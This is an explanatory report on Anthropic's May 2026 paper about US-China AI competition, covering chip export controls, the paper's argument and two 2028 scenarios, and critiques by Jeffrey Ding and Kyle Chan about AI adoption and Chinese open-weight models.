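# Anthropic's May 2026 paper on US-China AI competition: "2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership"

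## What Anthropic published in May 2026, and the background to it

On 14 May 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, published *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, a paper about the competition between the United States and China in artificial intelligence. Anthropic argues that the US and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party, and describes two scenarios for 2028, one in which American models are one to two years ahead and one in which Chinese developers are close behind or level. The company wrote the paper mainly for the US government, which already restricts the sale of advanced chips to China and could restrict it further.

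Anthropic calls the document a paper and, in passing, a post and an essay. The news site The Decoder, in *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, fairly called it a policy paper. Commentators have used the word "manifesto", perhaps partly because Alex Karp and Nicholas Zamiska had posted a 22-point summary of their book *The Technological Republic*, which sets out the outlook of the software company Palantir, earlier the same month. The blog essay *Science Fiction Double Feature* (2026) discussed the two texts together, calling Palantir's a "manifesto" and Anthropic's a "policy document".

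The paper was of interest partly because Anthropic published it. Anthropic describes its mission as getting humanity safely through the arrival of very powerful AI, and people concerned about AI safety have long worried about races, because a developer that fears a rival has a reason to skip precautions. A paper urging one side to extend its lead is in tension with that concern. In a February 2025 interview, the host of ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, how someone who had warned about racing came to support export controls. Amodei replied that the two positions "aren't really opposed". He was still concerned about a race, and his worry was that the US and China would be equally matched.

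The paper's timing also drew comment. President Trump was in Beijing on 14 and 15 May for a summit with Xi Jinping, as DIGITIMES reported, and had brought a group of American executives. They included Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia, whose chips are the main target of the controls. Huang was a last-minute addition, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's CEO Joins Trump in China With AI in the Spotlight* (2026). The Decoder thought the timing "no coincidence". The Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily called it "inexplicably ill-timed" and complained, in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), that the company should have been advocating dialogue. Anthropic does support talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, though it thinks they will go best if America has a large lead. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) reported that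 chip controls were absent from the summit discussions, but that the two governments agreed to resume talks on AI governance.

Congress was paying closer attention. In March the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would make chipmakers do more to prevent smuggling. The vote came a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). On 22 April the committee advanced a large batch of export control bills, which it announced in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking equipment. Another bill in the batch, H.R. 8283, targets foreign adversaries who extract the technical features of closed American AI models. The administration, meanwhile, had held back from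 significant new curbs, according to Bloomberg's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026). Anthropic therefore published its paper while the committee and the White House disagreed over how soon to tighten the rules.

### The terms of the debate

*Compute* is the processing power of the advanced chips that developers use to train and run AI models. Answering users' requests, which engineers call inference, also takes a great deal of compute. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time.

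A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds to an input. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, so users can remove the developer's safeguards. Chinese developers have often released strong models this way, whereas Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private.

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Anthropic calls it a "distillation attack" when a developer does this in violation of the model owner's terms, for instance by opening thousands of fraudulent accounts and collecting the model's answers.

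*Export controls* are rules that forbid the sale of certain goods or technology abroad without a government licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces the US controls relevant to this report. They apply to foreign-made products that contain more than a minimal share of American content, so a chip made in Taiwan can still need a US licence. The controls cover the sale of chips but not remote access to them, so a Chinese company may lawfully rent time in a Southeast Asian data centre on chips that it could not lawfully buy.

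*Transformative AI* is the loosest term of the lot. Broadly it means AI able to change economies and the balance of power, and in the paper Anthropic explains it mostly through a phrase of Amodei's, a "country of geniuses in a data center". The company had been more exact a year earlier, when its preferred term was "powerful AI". In a submission to the White House, Anthropic (2025) listed four properties of such a system:

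- It matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines.
- It can use every interface available to a person doing digital work.
- It can reason on its own through tasks lasting hours, days or even weeks.
- It can control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

### American chip controls from 2022 to May 2026

Before 2022 the US mostly restricted chips by company, and Huawei was the best-known target. In October 2022 the Biden administration began to restrict them by performance. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Congress that the rules covered chips that exceeded thresholds on two measures, total processing power and the speed of the connection between chips. Nvidia avoided the restrictions by making versions of its restricted A100 and H100 for China, called the A800 and H800,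 with the connection slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

Several more rounds of new rules and new chips followed, which the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) sets out by date. In October 2023 the bureau rewrote the test to consider total processing performance and performance density, which is roughly processing power for a given area of chip. The new test covered the A800 and H800. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has fewer processing cores but works well for inference because it has a lot of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. In December 2024 the bureau restricted high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment, and added 140 Chinese and China-linked entities to its list of restricted buyers. By then the United States had also negotiated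 with Japan and the Netherlands, home to important equipment makers, to bring their rules closer to its own.

The most ambitious measure never took effect. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule exempted 18 partner countries. Most other countries could have bought advanced chips under licence, up to a cap, while the bureau would have refused licences for China, Russia and North Korea by default. The rule would also have limited Chinese access to computing centres in third countries. The Trump administration rescinded it on 13 May 2025, two days before it was due to apply.

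The second Trump administration first tightened the controls, then loosened them. It required Nvidia to seek a licence for the H20 in the spring of 2025, reversed this in the summer, and in August approved sales on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains how the administration put this into law the following month. For chips up to about the H200's level, the bureau replaced its presumption of denial, which some lawyers regard as effectively a ban, with case-by-case review. The chips must first be tested in a US laboratory, and the government collects a 25% tariff when they enter the country for testing.

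When Anthropic's paper came out, the US still refused by default to license its best AI chips for China and still restricted high-bandwidth memory and advanced chipmaking tools. It would consider applications for the H200 and weaker chips, and it had no rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips abroad. The easing had not yet restored Nvidia's business in China. Semafor reported on the eve of the summit that Huang had said in April that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from around 90% to zero.

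### What Anthropic had said about China before

Amodei's best-known early statement is *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in late January 2025, the week DeepSeek's R1 model helped cut Nvidia's share price by about 17%. The essay argued that R1 did not show the export controls had failed. Many people thought it did, because a Chinese company had come close to American models at low cost.

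He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability had been falling by about a factor of four a year. DeepSeek's V3, the model underneath R1, came near the performance of American models seven to ten months older, and its lower cost was roughly what the trend predicted. He argued that developers spend such savings on training bigger models, because a smarter model is worth so much. The number of chips used to train the most advanced models therefore keeps rising, and he expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to need millions of them. Smugglers can hide a billion dollars' worth of chips, but hiding a hundred billion dollars' worth would be much harder. If China could get millions of chips, the world would be "bipolar", with powerful AI on both sides. If it could not, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a while, and the US and its allies might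 turn a temporary lead into a lasting one because AI can help to build better AI.

The 2026 paper's two scenarios are recognisably these two worlds, described in more detail. But the essay was more generous to DeepSeek than the paper is to Chinese developers. Amodei called DeepSeek's staff talented engineers and said that he did not see them as adversaries; he objected to the government they answer to. In a footnote, he declined to take any position on reports that DeepSeek had distilled Western models.

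The March 2025 submission turned the essay's arguments into policy requests. Anthropic asked the government to ban the H20, spend more on enforcement, and require high-risk countries to sign anti-smuggling agreements before hosting more than 50,000 American chips. It also asked for a lower limit on orders that needed no licence. The limit was then 1,700 H100s per order, worth about $40 million. In *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*, Rachyl Jones of Semafor (2025) noted that this put the company at odds with Nvidia and with Microsoft, which had just publicly attacked the diffusion rule. Jones also quoted Amodei, who had said a month earlier that the rule was "of less immediate concern to me".

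At the end of April, Anthropic "strongly" supported the rule in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) and called it essential to winning the competition with China. It argued that the rule would hold China at the current level of chip technology while everyone else's chips improved, so that by 2027 countries stuck with older chips could face training costs ten times higher. It added that the first nation to develop powerful AI would gain "a decisive strategic advantage". A public summary, *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), described smugglers hiding processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packing them alongside live lobsters. The administration scrapped the rule two weeks later.

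Anthropic kept objecting as the controls loosened. In July 2025 it praised most of the White House's AI Action Plan but opposed resuming H20 sales to China, arguing that no Chinese chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth. In an interview at Davos in January 2026, Amodei said that selling the H200 to China was "crazy" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", as reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). Anthropic has a commercial interest in tighter controls because they would hold back its Chinese competitors. But Nvidia is also a major investor in Anthropic, as Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) pointed out, so opposing Nvidia's sales does not obviously benefit Anthropic financially.

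All these statements make the same central claim, that compute determines who leads and that the controls work but have gaps. The expected date is harder to determine.

| Statement | What Anthropic or Amodei expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay, January 2025 | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | Most likely 2026–2027 |
| Anthropic to the White House, March 2025 | Powerful AI | As soon as late 2026 or 2027 |
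| Anthropic on the diffusion rule, April 2025 | Powerful AI | May emerge by 2027 |
| Anthropic's paper, May 2026 | Transformative AI | Expected to have arrived in 2028 |

This may be a delay of a year or more. All four documents use the "country of geniuses" image, so the milestone is about the same despite the changes of name. But the 2025 statements estimate when such systems would first appear, while the paper describes a year by which they should already exist, so an arrival in late 2027 would fit every row. Anthropic continued to describe policy action as urgent. In April 2025 it wrote that the window for export controls was "now—not later", and in May 2026 it wrote that the decisions policymakers made that year would determine the future of the technology.

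Anthropic's position changed most on distillation, which Amodei had earlier mentioned only in a footnote. In February 2026, according to The Decoder, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By May, the company was calling distillation industrial espionage and giving it as one of two main explanations for how Chinese developers keep up, along with their access to restricted chips.

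## The paper's argument, step by step

Anthropic's argument is a chain in which most steps depend on earlier ones. The company does not number its premises, and they are spread over several parts of the paper, but in order they are roughly these:

1. Transformative AI is near, and should have arrived by 2028.
2. The political systems that produce the most capable AI will shape the rules for its use.
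3. If the Chinese Communist Party led, AI would strengthen repression in China and abroad, and would shift military power towards Beijing.
4. Compute decides who leads.
5. China is short of compute, but its developers stay close by getting hold of restricted American chips and by copying American models.
6. If the US and its allies put a stop to both, they could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

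The conclusion is that they should do so now, in 2026.

### Why it matters who leads

Anthropic gives two reasons to think transformative AI is close. Models improve predictably as developers add computing power and data, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Developers also increasingly use AI to build the next AI, which should speed up progress further. Anthropic's main example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected partners in April 2026, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. With access to Mythos, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

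Amodei explains the idea of a "country of geniuses" in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay that the paper cites. He writes that a developer could run millions of copies of such a model at 10 to 100 times human speed, and that the copies could work separately or together. He asks the reader to imagine 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. He is less definite about the date than the paper is, writing that powerful AI might be one or two years away or considerably further.

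The date matters because export controls would have to hold only for a short time if powerful AI is close. Amodei thinks China is several years behind the US in making advanced chips in quantity, and that the critical period for building powerful AI falls within those years. If transformative AI were twenty years off, China might build its own chip industry first, and the controls would achieve much less.

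Anthropic mostly asserts, without much explanation, that the country that builds AI first would get to shape the rules. It adds that these rules will help determine whether AI is safe and whose interests it serves. The reasoning is clearer in the optimistic scenario, where a large American lead makes the US and its allies more attractive partners, and the growing coalition buys American AI and sets the norms.

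The paper develops its argument about repression more fully. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to watch and punish for them, which has limited what they could do. Amodei explains that people are often unwilling to be inhumane beyond a certain point, and that AI systems would have no such limit. Anthropic's example is Xinjiang, where state security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric data and the monitoring of communications. It expects frontier AI to make such systems cheaper, more pervasive and more sophisticated, and says that China's exports of surveillance technology already help autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent. It singles out the Chinese Communist Party because China is the only country besides the US with well-funded, highly talented developers close to the frontier.

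Anthropic argues that when a new model becomes able to find vulnerabilities or coordinate a drone swarm, the government that controls it can put that ability to military use in "weeks, not years". A lead in AI would also lead to an advantage in other technologies, because better models would speed up research in semiconductors, biotechnology and materials. If a Chinese developer had built a model like Mythos first, the Party would have had the first chance to use it against American infrastructure. Amodei went further in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published a few weeks after the paper, writing that a nation three years behind in AI could be in the position of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines.

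Anthropic also wants a large lead for safety reasons, regardless of what the Party would do with AI. It argues that if Chinese developers are level or close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models quickly and skip safety measures, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It also argues that Chinese developers take fewer precautions than American ones and often release capable models as open weights, with safeguards that can be removed. In January, Amodei had described the benefit of a lead as a "buffer", since denying chips to autocracies would slow them by a few years, and democracies could spend some of that time building AI more carefully. The argument expands on his 2025 reply to ChinaTalk that his worry was two equally matched sides.

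### Why compute decides the outcome

Anthropic thinks China's developers need more than compute, and it credits them with world-class talent, plenty of data and abundant cheap energy. But it claims that none of this matters much without enough chips. Most past gains in AI capability came simply from using more compute. Inference needs compute too, so a shortage limits both how good a country's models are and how widely it can use them.

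Some observers reply that scarcity will make Chinese developers more inventive, and that better algorithms will make up for missing chips. Anthropic answers that algorithmic improvements are "both a function and a multiplier of compute ...", which is probably the most important piece of reasoning in the paper.

Algorithmic improvements are a multiplier on compute because they get more out of every chip, so a developer with ten times as many chips has ten times as much to gain from them. They also depend on compute because researchers discover better algorithms by running experiments on chips. A developer with more chips can run more experiments and will tend to make more discoveries. As AI models take over more of the research, developers will also use chips to run the AI researchers themselves. An advantage in compute therefore leads to better algorithms and better models, which help build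 their successors. Anthropic concludes that the lead would last. In January, Amodei had worried that an authoritarian country that reached this loop first might be very hard to catch.

Anthropic also disputes the objection that export controls push China to develop its own chips faster. It says Beijing was already spending heavily on this years before the controls, through the Made in China 2025 programme and a national chip investment fund, and that China's chipmakers are still held back. It expects the gap to widen, citing an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites executives at Chinese AI companies who call the chip shortage a chief constraint. It says the people in China who call the controls futile seem mostly to be officials and state media, who probably hope to influence Washington.

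Another reason for concentrating on chips is that Washington can restrict their sale, while it can do little about China's electricity supply or technical workforce. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, presented an earlier version of the argument to a Senate subcommittee in December 2025. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), he called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the most significant "controllable" factor that could let China close the gap. China trains far more scientists and engineers than the US and, by his figures, added over ten times as much electricity capacity in 2024.

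### How China stays close

Anthropic puts the American lead at only "at least several months", which is less than one would expect if compute decides who leads and China has so little of it. Anthropic attributes the smaller gap to two workarounds.

One method Chinese labs use is to get American chips despite the export controls, by smuggling them or renting them abroad. Anthropic calls this "illicit and evasive" access. "Evasive" covers the renting, which is lawful but which Anthropic treats as a loophole to close.

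The other is access to American models, by which Anthropic mainly means distillation. It says distillation gives Chinese developers near-frontier models at a fraction of the cost. It adds that these developers also use American models as tools for their own AI research. The paper gives this less space, though it follows directly from the reasoning about compounding. If good models speed up the making of better ones, a developer with access to Claude has a research advantage even if it never trains on Claude's answers.

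Anthropic expects tighter chip controls to hinder distillation as well, because a developer that has collected millions of answers from an American model still needs compute to train on them.

If both routes are closed, the company thinks "it may be possible" to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, but it gives no calculation for that figure. It also thinks it highly likely that people will look back on 2026 as the year American AI had its chance to break away.

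### The four fronts

Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts:

- Intelligence: which countries develop the most capable models.
- Domestic adoption: which countries make the best use of AI in their companies and public services.
- Global distribution: which countries supply the chips, data centres and models on which the world economy runs.
- Resilience: which countries stay politically stable through the economic changes that AI brings.

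Anthropic ranks intelligence first because it expects the abilities of the best models to cause the largest geopolitical changes. It also thinks better models attract more users at home and abroad, so success on this front helps on the next two.

Anthropic argues that a lead in model intelligence is not enough, because China could make up for weaker models by putting them to work faster in its economy and security services, and by selling cheap, subsidised AI to the rest of the world. It notes that Beijing already has a national programme for adoption, called AI+, and that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan promotes exports of American AI. Chhabra had warned in December that America could sprint ahead at the frontier and still "lose the marathon" if its companies and government were slow to adopt AI.

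Chhabra's testimony described three dimensions of the competition, which correspond to three of the paper's four fronts. The fourth, resilience, is new. Anthropic calls it important but says the paper will not focus on it. Anthropic gives no reason, and none of its three requests concerns resilience. The most likely explanation is that the paper is about policy towards China, while political stability during an economic upheaval depends mostly on domestic policy. Amodei took up that subject in June, when he proposed wage insurance, tax incentives for employers to keep staff and, if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, long-term income support.

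### The two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic describes both scenarios as hypothetical and gives no probability for either. What separates them is mostly what American policymakers do in the meantime.

| | Scenario one: a commanding American lead | Scenario two: neck and neck |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the best American and Chinese models | 12 to 24 months, and growing | A few months |
| Use at home | Adoption of powerful AI drives unprecedented growth in the US | China puts slightly weaker models to use faster, in its economy and its armed forces |
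| Who sells AI to the world | American companies; Chinese ones compete only in a narrow group of autocracies | Huawei and Alibaba have data centres around the world, especially in poorer countries |
| Cyber security | Democracies use AI to repair weaknesses, and Chinese hackers find it harder to get in and stay in | Chinese military hackers have got into more infrastructure in the US and most other countries |
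| Who sets the norms | Democracies | Authoritarian regimes |

In the first scenario, American developers release models in 2028 that are as large an advance as Mythos was in 2026, and China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic describes this interval as breathing room for democracies to set the rules. The lead then sustains itself by attracting allies, who buy American AI and help set the norms, and the best scientists and engineers, who want to work at the frontier. It also gives Washington leverage to get Beijing's cooperation on AI governance and trade.

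In the second scenario, American chips indirectly help China compete with American companies in markets those companies might otherwise have won. China still makes too few chips, and its chips are not very good. But it can supply its home market partly with American chips that its companies have bought under licence, smuggled in or rented abroad. This frees its own older chips for export to Huawei and Alibaba data centres in other countries. The models running there are second-tier, but they are cheap and work well enough, and customers can run them on their own premises. Anthropic compares this to the way Huawei sold its earlier products.

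The paper is not quite consistent about how badly the second scenario turns out. In the introduction, Anthropic describes Chinese companies catching up and "even overtaking America", and an "authoritarian triumph". In the full scenario, Chinese companies remain a few months behind, and Chinese models and hardware support a "non-trivial and rapidly growing" part of the world economy. That would be a serious loss for the US, but it falls short of a Chinese victory.

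In the full version, China also gains its advantage through adoption and price, although Anthropic ranks intelligence first. These points can be reconciled, because the country that uses its models better may come out ahead when the gap between models is a few months, but better use might not make up for a gap of two years. On this reading, Anthropic wants a large lead in intelligence partly because it is less confident that America would win on adoption.

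### What Anthropic asks Washington to do

The three requests follow from the premises about compute and the workarounds, and from the front of global distribution:

1. Close the loopholes in the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, including smuggling and the use of foreign data centres, and spend more on enforcement.
2. Restrict Chinese access to American models and deter distillation, for instance by making clear in law that it is illegal and by helping American developers to share information about it.
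3. Promote the export of American AI hardware and models, so that other countries build on them before Chinese suppliers can establish themselves.

### How the paper qualifies its case

Anthropic says its concern is with the Chinese Communist Party, not the Chinese people, and that it does not want to undermine the people's interests or ingenuity. It expresses respect for China's AI researchers and says it would worry about any powerful authoritarian government with frontier AI. In January, Amodei said the Chinese people are the most likely to suffer from AI-enabled repression.

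In that essay, Amodei also named other governments and companies that might misuse AI to seize power. He listed democracies with advanced AI second, because they might turn their new tools on their own citizens, and AI companies fourth. The paper discusses neither danger, so it gives a simpler picture of Anthropic's views than Amodei had given four months earlier.

Anthropic also objects to the word "race", because a race has a finish line and a winner, whereas Anthropic expects a continuing contest for advantage. But a few paragraphs later it uses the word itself, writing that the race for global AI leadership is in large part a race for compute.

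"2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership" says that estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models are "necessarily uncertain". If nobody knows exactly how far behind Chinese developers are today, it will be hard to tell whether a new policy has widened the gap.

Finally, Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts, an idea Amodei has since given more prominence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for developers to improve their models more slowly and for democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He meant this to be compatible with keeping the American lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) described the plan as seeking coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls", and repeated that authoritarian states must not build AI first. So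 Anthropic still argues for a lead, as it did in the May paper, but now puts much more emphasis on using that lead to develop AI more slowly.

### The premises that carry the most weight

Some of the premises matter less than others and could be somewhat wrong without weakening the argument much. For example, if transformative AI arrived in 2030, Anthropic would still want the US to be ahead and would have more time to work toward that.

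The case for wanting a lead depends heavily on the claim that better models quickly make a country more powerful. If countries gain power from AI only slowly, as their companies and armies learn to use it, a lead of 12 to 24 months in model capability may be worth much less than Anthropic thinks.

The policy requests depend on compute being decisive and on the two workarounds being the main reason Chinese developers keep up. If the developers keep up mainly through their own skill, closing the workarounds would not produce the lead Anthropic expects.

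The moral case depends on American leadership reducing repression, but it is not obvious how American leadership would do that. Amodei himself wrote that AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome within China, and that rival powers with equally strong AI could each still repress their own people. For the moral case to hold, an American lead would have to restrain what the Chinese Communist Party does at home, or at least limit what it can export.

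The safety argument depends on American developers using a large lead to be more careful. They could instead use it to go faster, either because they are competing with one another or because they want a larger lead.

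## The view that AI changes national power slowly, through adoption

Anthropic's case for a large lead assumes that a better model soon makes a country more powerful. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how technologies spread, thinks this usually takes decades. He responded to the paper about two weeks later in his newsletter, ChinAI, with *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, which lists seven assumptions he thought Anthropic had not justified. He doubts that Chinese AI would spread authoritarian rule abroad or that a big American lead would make AI safer, but his main objections are about how long AI takes to make a country more powerful.

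### The two-year window

Ding points out that in January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, and that Anthropic now says 2028. Ding says he has heard since 2017 that such systems are two years away, and compares them to the basketball player Bruno Caboclo, "always two years away from being two years away".

This is the weaker part of his case. The two dates are compatible, since an arrival in late 2027 would fit both. That earlier forecasts were premature is a reason to be wary of the next one, but it is not much evidence about how close the technology is.

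Ding's more important claim is that even if Anthropic is right about AI arriving in 2028, it might take ten years or more to make a real difference to national power. That would weaken the case for chip controls, because China would have more time to build its own chip industry.

### What electricity did to armies

Ding's evidence comes from what economists call general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. These keep improving, have uses in most industries, and need other inventions and new ways of working before they bring large gains. Replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came once owners gave each machine its own motor and rebuilt the plant to suit. American industry did this on a large scale only in the 1920s, four decades after the first major electrical inventions.

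With Allan Dafoe, then director of the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford, Ding looked for the same delay in armed forces. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, traced two uses of electricity from the first military version to general use:

| Use of electricity | First military version | First use in war | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio at sea | 1900, British fleet | 1904–1905 | 1914, Royal Navy |
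| Radio in aircraft | 1916–1918 | First World War, very ineffective | 1938, German air force |
| Electric firing of naval guns | Early 1870s, Royal Navy | First World War | Half the British battle fleet by 1914 |
| Electric-powered guns on land | 1950s, United States | Vietnam War | 1960s, United States |

Institutions caused much of the delay. The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to make it part of normal operations, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority. Captains at sea had made their own decisions, and radio let people on shore give them orders.

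People at the time also misjudged how electricity would change war. Popular writers imagined death rays, but the main effects were in communications. Even Bradley Fiske, a leader in electrifying the US Navy, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Ding sees the same mistake in Anthropic's interest in drone swarms, and expects AI's main military effects to come in less striking areas like logistics.

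Being first did not help much either. Russia was the first country to jam enemy radio in combat, in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak to build on this. Russian electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Ding and Dafoe conclude that a general-purpose technology favours armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry. By that standard, the US should benefit from AI, though China might too.

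They contrast electricity with the submarine, which had one main use and few civilian applications. The US Navy introduced the first modern submarine in 1900, and by 1913 every leading navy had a substantial fleet of them.

The submarine comparison weakens Ding's historical argument against Anthropic. AI as a whole may be like electricity, but Anthropic's military examples are particular applications, and some of those could spread as fast as submarines did. A few early uses of electricity also spread quickly. For example, other countries soon bought searchlights after the French used them during the siege of Paris in the Franco-Prussian War. So the history gives good reason to doubt that AI will transform whole armies by 2028, but less reason to doubt that an army could gain one or two dangerous new abilities by then.

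### Whether China is good at adoption

In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario, China has slightly weaker models but adopts them faster. Ding, by contrast, thinks China is better at inventing technology than at putting it to use. In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2024), he argued that scholars overrate China because they count inventions and neglect how widely a country uses them. He made the same case in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China’s Diffusion Deficit* (2024), comparing China with the Soviet Union of the 1960s. Soviet science was impressive, but the CIA found in 1969 that technology in ordinary use lagged behind the West's in every major industry.

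His main example is cloud computing, through which many companies would get access to AI. China has large cloud providers such as Alibaba, but Ding says its businesses adopt the cloud at half the American rate. Ding, in *China's AI Implementation Gap*, gives other signs of slow adoption:

- China ranked 83rd in the world on an index of access to and use of information technology, 67 places below the US.
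- Fewer than a tenth of its small and medium-sized companies had begun projects to run their business on data-based predictions, according to a 2020 report.
- It had less than half as many AI practitioners as the US, despite graduating more scientists and engineers.

He blames government policy for some of this. Censorship and rules on storing data in China have made it harder for small businesses to use foreign cloud services, and big state-owned companies have been reluctant to let other companies hold their data. ChinaTalk adds that Chinese companies have historically spent little on information technology. McKinsey estimated in 2014 that they spent 2% of revenue on it, half the global average. Many companies also lack the orderly data and standard procedures that cloud services require.

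Ding extends the argument to the armed forces. He believes the US military probably leads the world in using private technology companies to adopt cloud computing. In a forthcoming paper he finds that China lags well behind the US in sharing technology, facilities and staff between military and civilian industry, despite Beijing's policy of "military-civil fusion".

If Ding is right, the US would still be ahead even if both countries had equally good models, and Anthropic's second scenario would be much less frightening. But the cloud comparison in *China's AI Implementation Gap* is from 2018, when over 85% of American companies used the cloud, and ChinAI gives no date for the newer version. Ding also acknowledges that China has moved very fast in some areas, including mobile payments and high-speed rail. And a chatbot may be easier to adopt than cloud computing was, since an employee can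 start using one without the company reorganising its data. Recent surveys of AI use in Chinese and American companies would be better evidence.

### The view that China is competing on adoption

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, also thinks Americans pay too much attention to the best models, but for a different reason. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are more focused on using AI throughout the economy than on building AI that matches humans at everything. He described them as running "several different AI races".

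One race is in efficiency. Chinese developers have fewer chips, so they have worked hard on models that need less computing. Many of their models activate only some of their parameters for each piece of text, and some save memory by storing parameters as less precise numbers. Another race is in adoption, which Chinese developers pursue by giving models away. A third is in physical products. The robot maker Unitree said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and Chinese carmakers are trying such robots on assembly lines. Chan thinks American companies lead in self-driving cars and in the models that control robots, but may struggle to match China's manufacturing. He also describes a race for self-sufficiency in chips, which American controls have encouraged.

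Chan and Ding agree that a country needs more than the best model. Ding thinks China is bad at adopting AI, so America has less to fear than Anthropic says. Chan thinks China has chosen to compete on adoption, so America could keep the best models and still lose ground. This puts Chan close to Anthropic, which lists domestic adoption and global distribution among its four fronts. He also supports export controls, but he wants them to be selective and wants most of Washington's effort to go into strengthening American AI.

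Ding and Chan disagree more in their conclusions than in their evidence. Ding measures how widely ordinary Chinese companies use technology. Chan mostly describes government priorities, a few favoured industries, and the popularity of Chinese models with developers abroad. China could do well in all of those areas while a typical Chinese company remained slow to change.

### How far Chinese open-weight models have spread

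Chan's case is strongest on foreign use. Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, counted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. The commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes a cycle in which wide use helps Chinese developers improve their models, which then attract more users. Anthropic expects a similar cycle, driven by compute, to favour America.

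The main attraction of Chinese open models is their price. They cost 60 to 90% less than American ones, according to an employee of OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. In a discussion published by Brookings, a speaker estimated that they offer about 90% of an American model's capabilities. The start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and says it saves millions, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter as cost gap widens*. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, reports that African developers choose on affordability, access and agency. Munga thinks Washington is racing to the frontier and missing a second race to spread the technology. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026), published by the Center for Strategic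 and International Studies, similarly warns that America's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

Chinese models averaged 11% of OpenRouter's traffic in 2025. By July 2026 they held the top five places, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). In August Fortune (2026) reported that Chinese models had over 60% of the traffic and American models about 30%, and that American companies on the platform were sending 58% of their traffic to Chinese models.

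OpenRouter is a poor guide to the whole market, though. It attracts developers who want to switch between models, and its figures leave out companies that buy Claude directly from Anthropic. It also measures usage in tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, and cheap models earn little per token. If the price difference above held for all of the traffic, American models would still bring in 1.25 to five times as much revenue as Chinese ones, despite handling half as many tokens.

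Spending data from the payments company Ramp are consistent with this. Fortune (2026) reported that in July, 6.1% of the businesses that paid for AI were paying for platforms that serve open and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January, though Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated. So Anthropic was right in May that businesses were adopting Chinese open-weight models more slowly than closed frontier ones, but it may have played down their popularity too quickly.

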